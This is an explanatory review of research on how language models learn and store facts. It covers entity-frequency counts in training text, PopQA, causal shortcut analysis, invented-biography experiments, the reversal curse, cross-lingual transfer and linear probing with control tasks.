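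Names also make counting difficult. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Buffalo", which can mean a city, an animal or an American football team. The team may also appear as "the Bills" or just "the team". *LUMOS* (2026) searches OLMo 2's whole pretraining text for exact strings and draws its rare group from entities that appear exactly once, but some of those may be more common under another spelling.

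Entity linking, which uses context to decide which Wikipedia or Wikidata entry a name refers to, is a partial remedy. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it contained both the main entity in the question and the answer. They read one such document for each of 300 trivia questions. A third of the documents had enough information to answer the question, 27% had some useful information, and 40% had none.

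Gottesman and colleagues did better on a smaller collection, English Wikipedia. To find passages about an entity, they combined the links that editors had added, an entity linker and a program that matches phrases like "the team" to names. They tested this on 1,000 entities and had another language model judge whether each passage was about the right one. More than 97% of the passages were, however many they retrieved. As they retrieved more, the share fell to 84% for a search for the exact name and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included nicknames.

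The easiest substitute for counting is the number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page, which works even for models whose training text is secret. But page views measure what people look up, and only indirectly what they write about. They also change over time and reflect only the subject, not the answer. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages containing both subject and answer tracked model accuracy better than page views did.

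### Relevant documents and accuracy

Kandpal and colleagues compared their document counts with models' answers to two sets of questions. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% right when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were about ten thousand. Counting documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, also predicted accuracy, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. The simpler counts probably seemed to work because common entities appear alongside other entities more often.

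Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are just harder by measuring how well human annotators answered Natural Questions, a set of search queries. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The result shows that questions about rare facts are not harder to read. It doesn't show whether people would remember the answers any better than a model.

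Their second check was to change the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web crawl. Then they sampled 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained the model again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original text. It changed little on questions that had few, because the first model had also done badly on those.

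This is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy, though the deletion removed about 30% of C4 and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues dealt with this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training would lower accuracy on those questions too. They could have measured that effect by training a third model with a random 30% of C4 deleted.

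They also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on rare questions. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that trend to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times more than the largest BLOOM. Such a long extrapolation is weak evidence about how actual models of that size would perform, but it shows how slowly accuracy on rare facts was rising. Collecting more web text would not obviously help either, because questions with relatively few relevant documents in one of the five collections they studied tended to have relatively few in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97).

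### PopQA

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a test designed to include enough obscure subjects to show where models stop knowing the answers. The team randomly sampled triples for 16 relations from Wikidata and turned them into about 14,000 questions, such as "Who was the director of X?", each listed with its subject's monthly page views. PopQA has become a standard test of long-tail facts, which are facts about subjects that people rarely mention or look up.

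GPT-3 got 35% right, and GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters got 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues conclude that larger models mainly learn more about popular subjects. This sounds like a disagreement with Kandpal and colleagues, who found that size helps with rare facts, but a gain of four points fits a line that rises as slowly as theirs. (Neither result shows that a model lacks the facts it misses, and recent work on frontier models finds that they have encoded many rare facts that they fail to recall.)

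The link between popularity and accuracy varied by relation. It was clear for film directors, but for "In what country is X?" accuracy was high regardless of popularity. Mallen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were guessing from the names, since a guess works as well for an obscure village as for a famous one. When accuracy doesn't vary with popularity, it can therefore be weak evidence of stored facts.

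Giving GPT-3 a Wikipedia paragraph found by a search system corrected its answer on 17% of questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 10%. Looking facts up only for less popular subjects, as measured by page views, gave the best score, 46.5%.

*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same decline from popular to obscure entities in GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B. Popularity is relative to the field, though, and on academic topics GPT-4 answered only 16% of questions correctly even for the best-known entities. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) checked more than 8,900 scholarly references from 38 models. They found that recall follows an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithm of the number of parameters and the logarithm of how much the training data covers the topic. A larger model can therefore make up for thinner coverage, and more coverage can make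 up for a smaller model. The formula explains 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a single family.

### Obama and Chicago

None of these studies can show what a model learned from its training documents. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but BERT's training text mentions him most often alongside Chicago. A model that relies only on the city most associated with Obama, and not on the word "born", will complete "Barack Obama was born in ___" with Chicago. The direct test would be to edit the text so that it mentioned Obama most often alongside Washington, retrain the model and see whether its answer changed. Doing this for thousands of facts would be too expensive, so *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* estimates the result from the existing text and model.

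Elazar and colleagues considered three shortcuts:

- **Exact sentence.** The model has seen this very sentence and repeats its ending, so a paraphrase may defeat it.
- **Pattern with answer.** The model gives the answer that appears most often with the template, whatever the subject.
- **Subject with answer.** The model gives the answer that appears most often with the subject, whatever the template asks.

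They drew a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing directly influences another and a missing arrow means that it doesn't. In their graph, the facts of the world influence how often each subject appears with each answer, and those counts determine which answer appears most often with a subject. A relation influences which templates writers use to express it. Facts, templates and counts together produce the training text, the text produces the model, and the model and the prompt produce the prediction.

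The graph shows which variables are confounders, meaning that they influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. For the third shortcut, the cause X is whether an answer is the subject's most frequent companion, and the outcome Y is whether the model gives that answer. The confounder Z is how often the two appear together. The backdoor formula removes its influence:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), with the sum running over the values z of Z.

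The term do(X) means that someone sets X, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. In an invented example, 100 answers rank first for their subjects and 100 do not. Of the first group, 70 appear with their subject often, and of the second only 10. The model gives a first-ranked answer 50% of the time when the pair is common and 10% when it is rare. For the other answers, the rates are 20% and 5%. A plain comparison gives 38% against 6.5%, a gap of 31.5 points. But 80 of the 200 pairs are common, so the formula weights the common pairs by 0.4 and the rare ones by 0.6 in both groups:

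0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 26%

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 11%

The estimated effect of ranking first is 15 points, and the rest of the gap comes from the counts.

To make the comparisons fairer, Elazar and colleagues used matching, pairing each first-ranked answer with the next most common answer for the same subject and prompt. Apple's web browser Safari, for example, appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256.

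The right answer is often also the entity that appears most often with the subject in the training text, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model knows the fact or is relying on that frequency. They wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which change the relation but keep the type of answer. For example, "X worked for Y" becomes "X acquired Y", and "X is located in Y" becomes "X was constructed outside of Y". A model that still gives the most frequent entity is ignoring the relation.

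For each of the three ways the text can favour an answer, the table shows how much more often a model gives that answer as a result, in percentage points.

| Model | Exact sentence | Pattern with answer | Subject with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| Average of 25 retrained BERT-base models | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's text | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

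Models with random weights stayed within one point of zero on the first and third shortcuts and within about four points on the second, so the effects on BERT are too large to be noise, except perhaps the smallest. The 18.54 is an average difference over matched pairs, and many of the prompts behind it are anti-patterns that nobody would ask. Elazar and colleagues therefore go too far when they read it as the share of BERT-base's predictions that depend on the object appearing most often with the subject.

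The effect also varies widely between relations. Averaged over the 25 retrained models, the subject shortcut accounts for 57.6 points for capitals and 57.7 for manufacturers, but only 1.9 for birthplaces. The Obama example illustrates the idea well, but it is about a birthplace, where the shortcut has little effect.

Some of the large effects may instead occur because BERT mostly ignores "not", as Kassner and Schütze had shown. The anti-patterns for capitals include "X is not the capital of Y", and those for continents, where the effect is 50.8 points, include "X is not located in Y". A model that has stored that Paris is the capital of France but ignores the "not" will answer "France", just as a model using the shortcut would.

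The method depends on the assumption that the researchers have observed every variable that influences both cause and outcome. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. They mention sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much a hidden confounder could distort a result, but leave it to future work. They also control only roughly for the confounder they did observe, because they sorted the counts into five broad bins. The top bin holds everything above 1,000, so Paris with France (31,535 sentences) and Paris with Germany (3,042) are treated as equally common.

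### Shallow association or ordinary learning

People also remember best what they meet often. Someone who has read a thousand times that Paris is the capital of France, and once where Adriaan Pauw was born, will probably know only the first, and we would not usually call that a shallow heuristic. We would expect any learner with limited memory to show the dependence on frequency found in Kandpal's and Mallen's results. It counts against a model only if the model has learned nothing from the repetition beyond an association between two names.

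The two readings predict different results when the question changes, as in the anti-patterns. Another test is to change the subject's name. If a model learns only links between strings, text about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" should not help it answer a question about "Pelé", though both names refer to the same person.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, using each subject's Wikipedia title and its other names. Pythia-12B said correctly that David Guetta is a DJ, but it called Jack Back, another name for the same man, an actor. For models with public training text, they counted how often the text used each particular name and how often it mentioned the person under any name. The two counts tend to rise together, so they computed partial correlations, which measure how X and Y vary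 together once Z is held fixed:

ρ(X, Y | Z) = (ρ(X, Y) − ρ(X, Z) ρ(Y, Z)) / √((1 − ρ(X, Z)²)(1 − ρ(Y, Z)²))

When questions used the Wikipedia title, Pythia-12B's accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.148 with the count for the person and −0.009 with the count for the name. Mentions under other names seem to have helped, but this is weak evidence against a purely string-based association, since a correlation of 0.148 accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Nishida and colleagues also had to drop about six in seven combinations of fact and name because the entity linker never found the person or that name in the text.

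Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, looked for the same kind of transfer between languages. They tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points in its training and counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer of each fact. By the end of training, the logarithm of the count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a right answer. The correlation is so high partly because each probability is an average over a group of facts, which hides the differences between single facts.

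Another of their tests shows more clearly how well the count predicts single facts. For each language, they chose the threshold that best separated the facts the model got right from those it got wrong. In English the best threshold was 108 documents, and the resulting rule was correct for 82% of facts. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a right answer would have done nearly as well.

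In the other languages, the model got between 134 and 384 facts right that fell below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English. Their evidence is that the model's internal states for these questions became more similar to those for the English versions than they did for rare facts it got wrong. But many of the unexpected correct answers concern continents and religions, where there are few possible answers and guesses are often right. Transfer and guessing probably both contribute.

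Gottesman and colleagues followed learning more closely, because they knew which training steps mentioned each entity. Their largest model lost some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in a stretch of training, and gained some that had appeared ten times or fewer. They conclude that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns. For common facts, the model did better when the text named both entities instead of using phrases like "the 47th president". Some of the rare successes may again be guesses, since PopQA contains relations that are easy to guess.

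They also tested how firmly the model kept to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model gave the false answer less often when the subject and the true answer had often appeared together in training. A knowledge base should resist contradiction in this way, but a strong association between two names would produce the same result.

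Frequency can also be a clue to the answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B. On logarithmic scales, the counts had a correlation of 0.62 with the countries' areas. A model could therefore often tell which of two countries is larger by choosing the one mentioned more often in its training text. Its accuracy would rise with the difference in frequency even if it had stored no areas.

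### Frequency and the form of a stored fact

Frequency also seems to affect how a model represents a relation. Inside the network, the subject's name becomes a list of numbers s, and many layers of computation turn it into another list o, which determines the answer. For some relations, a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

o ≈ W s + b

Here W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers, and both are the same for every subject. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested when such a formula works. For example, they used it to change the model's internal numbers for Miles Davis so that the model would output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument. Their score for a relation is the share of such edits that succeed.

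Across about two dozen relations, the score correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. The score was nearly perfect for relations whose pairs appeared together more than about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B's training text. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

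A model can recall facts that a linear formula does not capture, so the formula is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, though the formula scored only 44% and each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average in the training text.

Merullo and colleagues also used the formula's quality to predict how often a term had appeared in the training text. For answers, about 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, which could be useful for models whose training text is secret. Some predictions were badly wrong, such as 974,550 appearances for the constellation Boötes, which actually appeared 2,817 times. Predictions of how often subject and answer appeared together were barely better than always guessing the average.

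Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a weaker link with frequency in the newer OLMo-3-7B. Over 28 relations, the correlation was 0.46 with how often subject and answer appeared together and 0.57 with the answer's own frequency. They used a rank correlation and scored the formula by how often it reproduced the model's own answer, so the lower figures don't contradict the earlier ones. The correlation was higher, at 0.74, with how readily the subject's name evokes the answer without a question, which they measured with the prompt "X is known for". A country's name often evokes its capital, while a person's name seldom evokes their father. Frequent pairing in the training text may be the reason, but a correlation across 28 relations can't establish that.

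Rohweder and colleagues also noticed that a model may confuse one person with another. A model associated the name of the actor Barry Sobel with "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. Even an exact count of the documents about the actor would do little to explain answers that are really about the rabbi. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing people and writing every sentence about them in the training text.

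## Training models on invented facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. They drew all of these at random except the city of work, which is where the employer has its headquarters. Because the names are unrelated to the other facts, guessing from a name, which helped BERT with Jean Marais, would not help here.

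Each biography has one sentence per attribute, and a program picks the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and ends with the city where she worked. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a next-word model with 124 million parameters only on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a smaller set of questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company Anya Briar Forger worked for. Finally, they asked the same six questions about the other half. The model had been trained on those people's biographies but not on any questions about them. Only exact matches counted as correct.

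This split removes the doubt, present in every test of a web-trained model, about whether the training data included the test question and its answer. A model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or from a quiz page with the same question and answer.

### One biography or five

With a single biography per person, the model learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the people in the test half. Over half of that score came from birth dates, which always followed the name directly and which the model got right 33% of the time. The model could learn nearly all the answers about the people in the training half, so fine-tuning was not the obstacle. A model with 682 million parameters that Allen-Zhu and Li trained for 1,350 passes over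 the text also failed.

More varied text made a large difference:

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, same order of sentences | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in shuffled order | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

The model in the top row can complete any of the 100,000 biographies, so it holds in some form even the facts it fails to give when asked. A wrong answer therefore does not show that a fact is absent, and a model that recites a fact perfectly may not be able to use it for anything else. Some of BERT's correct answers on LAMA may be recitation of this kind.

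### Where the model stores an employer

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the failure to the text that precedes a fact in training. In a biography with a fixed order, the employer comes after the name, birth date, birth city, university and field of study. The details between the name and the employer identify a person about as well as the name does. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with someone else. The model can learn that whoever was born on a certain date in Princeton and studied at MIT works for Meta, without ever connecting Meta with the name, which is all that a question supplies.

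To check this, they froze the model and trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from its last layer at different points in a biography. In the single-biography model, the classifier got the employer right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was right almost every time as soon as the model had read the person's name. The classifier can't have simply learned the answers itself, because it failed at that point in the single-biography model. A related classifier saw only the name, and its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions that each model answered.

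The failure also depends on the rest of the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. They also tried adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuning the model on questions about the celebrities alone. Accuracy on everyone else rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though the text about those people had not changed. Adding general English text instead of the celebrities did not have this effect. The web has plenty of celebrities and quiz pages, so a real model probably won't fail as completely as the one in the top row, even on a fact it has read in only one form.

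They also trained a masked model like BERT, which did well on birth dates and fields of study but badly on other attributes. When only part of "Bellevue, WA" is masked, such a model can fill it in from the other part without linking either part to the person. This kind of training works best on single-token answers like those in LAMA.

### The reversal curse

Users can query a knowledge base that holds the triple (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) from either end. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether the same is true of a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. A further 30 appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such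 sentences can run either way. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, and the test questions used other wordings.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. Strict marking doesn't explain the zeros, because Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the set, and found no significant difference in 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes. GPT-3 could reverse a sentence at least 96% of the time when it was in the prompt, but not when the model had only learned it in training.

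They then looked for the same effect in real facts. GPT-4 correctly named the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Asked to name a child of each parent, it gave the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for 33% of the pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Because GPT-4 had already got every pair right in the other direction, the 33% should be compared with 100%, not 79%.

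The celebrity results are weaker evidence than the results with fictitious names, and Berglund and colleagues call them tentative. They did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on. A question that names a celebrity's mother also starts from an obscure person, and models do badly on obscure subjects in any order. GPT-4 may also have been trained to withhold details about private individuals, but the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

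### Why the reverse is missing

Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", the update makes B more probable after A, and nothing in that step rewards making A more probable after B. The probabilities of the two names are linked by

p(A, B) = p(A) p(B | A) = p(B) p(A | B)

If p(A) and p(B) stay fixed, anything that raises p(B | A) must raise p(A | B) by the same factor. But a next-word model computes the two conditional probabilities from different inputs, and training does not force them to agree. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) is named for this problem, because the model learns one way of splitting the joint probability into factors and not the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that if the training text contains only the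 forward relation, the right answer to a reverse question scores exactly the same as every wrong one. This is close to what Berglund and colleagues measured.

If next-word training causes the reversal curse, other kinds of training should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-word prediction but trained on every text a second time with the words in reverse order, leaving names intact, which also helped a great deal. They argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because most things are mentioned rarely, so many facts never appear in both orders.

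Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what such remedies do inside the model. Reversal worked only when training had made the model predict the first entity as well as the second. Even then, the internal states looked more like two separate entries than one fact that serves both directions. If that is right, a model that can name both Tom Cruise's mother and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has learned two facts where Wikidata needs only one.

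*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that a network represents the same person differently when it reads the name than when it predicts it. This is compatible with the account based on next-word training, which would explain why the model is never trained on the reverse question. Inconsistent representations would then explain why training on the forward question doesn't carry over to it.

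One objection is that Berglund and colleagues taught models their invented facts by fine-tuning, whereas models learn most facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that models generalise worse from facts learned in fine-tuning than from facts in the prompt. But Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models they had trained from scratch, so fine-tuning can't be the whole cause.

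### How a model goes from guessing to recall

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked a 44-million-parameter model as it trained on biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. They wrote 25 templates for each attribute and, for each person, held out five of them for testing. The model therefore never trained on the test sentences, though it did train on the same templates with other people's names.

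The researchers also knew exactly what a guesser would score. If an attribute has K equally likely values, a model that cannot tell one person from another can do no better than an average loss of log K, where loss is the negative log probability of the right answer. For a birthplace chosen from 800 cities, that is about 6.7. Any model that does better must have learned something about particular people. LAMA's majority guesser is a less exact baseline, because real names can hint at the answers.

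The model learned in three stages. It quickly picked up which values were possible and reached the guesser's loss. Its loss then plateaued there for a long time, which grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to link individuals to their attributes only after this plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a network draws on. When they trained a new network with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. The network apparently has to learn to attend to the name before it can store much about the person. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau, which may partly explain why including celebrities helped with everyone else in the earlier experiment.

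As soon as the model began to recall facts, it began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training text. It was less confident in these answers than in those about people it had trained on, but far more confident than guessing would justify. A confident answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is stored.

Fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what the model had learned about the old ones. Most of the loss came in the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Fine-tuning on people from the original text did not cause this damage. It is therefore unlikely that Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model failed because the question training had erased its facts.

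Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, watched single facts arrive in a much larger model. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and slipped in passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. For each passage, they tested an exact sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a conclusion that requires combining several sentences. Each exposure raised the log probability of the right answer. The gain was largest for the exact sentence and smallest for the combined conclusion, and all of it began to fade as training moved on to other text. They measured the share of the gain that survived as

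R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ₀) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

where ℓ₀ is the log probability before the first exposure, ℓ₁ is its peak after the last, and ℓ(t) is its value t steps after that peak. R falls from 1 along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. If real facts behave in the same way, a model may have read a long-tail fact several times and lost most of each gain before the next mention. Two facts with the same count in the training text could then end up with very different probabilities, depending on when they appeared.

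### Facts planted at set frequencies

More recent studies plant facts in models closer in size and training text to real ones. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, adding invented biographies and other passages from zero to 256 times each. Models memorised a passage better the more often it appeared relative to the size of the training text, so a passage that appeared once was memorised better in the smaller collection. The corpus thresholds reported for real models, such as 108 documents for an English fact in OLMo-7B, may therefore not hold for a model trained on more text.

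Hubble's invented biographies are less tightly controlled than Allen-Zhu and Li's. Wei and colleagues chose names that fit the nationalities to make the biographies plausible, so a model could again guess a nationality from a name.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models on 2,048 invented facts, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks. They expanded each fact into short, varied texts, such as an advertisement or a forum reply, and tested the models with four-way multiple-choice questions. The accuracy of a 360-million-parameter model rose from 34% with no exposure to 96%. Most of the gain came in the first 300 exposures, and little came after 1,000.

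The 34% is higher than the 25% expected from blind guessing. In a second set, about invented people with ordinary names, the model got 60% right without having read anything about them. Gaber and colleagues suspect that the invented people overlap with real ones or that the generated questions are flawed. So even a test on invented facts needs a control in which the model has never seen them.

Their main question was whether a fact learned in one language is available in another. They planted each fact N_A times in language A and N_B times in language B, and fitted

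accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

The ratio β_B / β_A compares the effect of one exposure in the other language with the effect of one in the language of the question. It was 0.9% between English and Arabic, indistinguishable from zero, and 5.9% in a 7-billion-parameter model. The ratio was still about zero for a model trained on English and a copy of English that had the same words and grammar but a different number for every token.

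This is strong evidence that a model's facts can stay tied to the tokens in which it learned them. It also casts some doubt on how many of OLMo-7B's unexpectedly correct answers in other languages came from transfer. But languages that share an alphabet often spell names alike, and Gaber and colleagues got far more transfer (a ratio of 82.7%) when the two copies of English shared half of each token's representation.

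It also matters whether repetitions are reworded or verbatim. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewording helps a great deal, while Chang and colleagues found that it doesn't. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, attribute the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update. Allen-Zhu and Li used 96, and Chang and colleagues used 2,048. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 64 got worse after about 20 verbatim repetitions of a document, while with rewording it kept improving until about 40. At a batch size of 256, rewording had almost no advantage.

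They also compared rewording a document with restating it more fully, as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers. The top row of the table shows the model before it saw any of the documents, and in every other row the model saw the same number of tokens about them. The model is OLMo-2 7B with a batch size of 1,024. A log probability closer to zero is better.

| Text about the documents | Log probability, fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
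|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% |
| Original only | −10.00 | 37.2% |
| Original and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% |
| Original, paraphrases and restatements | −9.56 | 40.3% |
| Restatements only | −11.99 | 42.3% |

The model trained only on restatements (bottom row) had the best multiple-choice score and the worst fill-in-the-blank score of the four trained models. A researcher using only a LAMA-style probe would have concluded that it had learned the least. Fill-in-the-blank questions may favour a model that has seen the original phrasing, while multiple-choice questions only require a model to recognise an answer. *The Future of Facts* reports that recall and recognition appear at different points in training.

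### Real facts and random ones

Invented biographies lack most of what makes real facts messy. Nobody's birthplace predicts their employer, everyone usually appears equally often, and no sentence about one person bears on another. In real text, facts overlap and imply one another, and a model can reach an answer in several ways at once. Most of the detailed results also come from small models. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar failures with a billion parameters and 20 million people, but that is still much smaller than current systems, and Lee and colleagues found that restatements helped larger models more. The 9.7% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model trained on the web can recite a fact but not answer a question about it.

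Experiments that change the training text about real facts give less clear-cut results. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents relevant to particular facts helped the model learn them, and removing such documents hindered it. But the model still failed to learn some facts after the additions, and it still learned others despite the removals.

According to *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026), experiments that train models on invented facts are also limited because they have mostly tested whether a model can reproduce what it read, and less often whether its internal states show which facts it has acquired.

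## Reading facts from a model's internal states

Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier read people's employers from their models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Such a classifier lets researchers look for a fact without asking the model to state it, so the test doesn't depend on the model choosing the right first word. But the classifier doesn't read the model's parameters directly. Hidden states also depend on the text the model has just processed, so a fact may be detectable in them for one question and not for another.

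### Training a linear probe

The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the countries where people were born. She runs the model on a few thousand names and saves h, the hidden state at the last token of each name in one chosen layer. She labels each h with the right country. The probe turns h into a probability for every country:

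p(country) = softmax(A h + b)

A is a table with one row of weights per country, and b holds one extra number per country. To score a country, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in that country's row, sums the results and adds the country's extra number. Training adjusts A and b until the right countries get high probabilities, and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on people whose names were not in its training set.

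If a probe accurately predicts people's birth countries from a model's hidden states, the hidden states could contain those countries. They could also contain little more than the names, with the probe learning from its labels that people called Giovanni tend to be Italian. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden states preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

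Their remedy is to give the same probe a task that only the probe could have learned. They studied parts of speech in ELMo, one of the models in the original LAMA comparison. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then computed

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

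A control task for birth countries might assign a random country to each first name, so that every Giovanni comes from Peru and every Ingrid from Japan. Suppose that, for people not in its training data, a probe gets 80% of the real countries right and 65% of the random ones, a selectivity of 15 points. It can only have reached 65% by memorising the country assigned to each first name, so it may have got much of its 80% in the same way.

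| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The accuracies on the real task are almost identical, but the probe with 1,000 units could memorise nearly all of the random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this.

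*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for looking nothing like language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best way to solve it is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.5% on the random tags and so looked unselective, although a different check had rated it the most selective of the probes compared. A high control score can reflect how clearly the hidden states identify each word as well as how much the probe can memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels.

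Researchers still use controls of this kind, often designed to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes' success might have depended on how early a hidden state came in the model's written reasoning, so the control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

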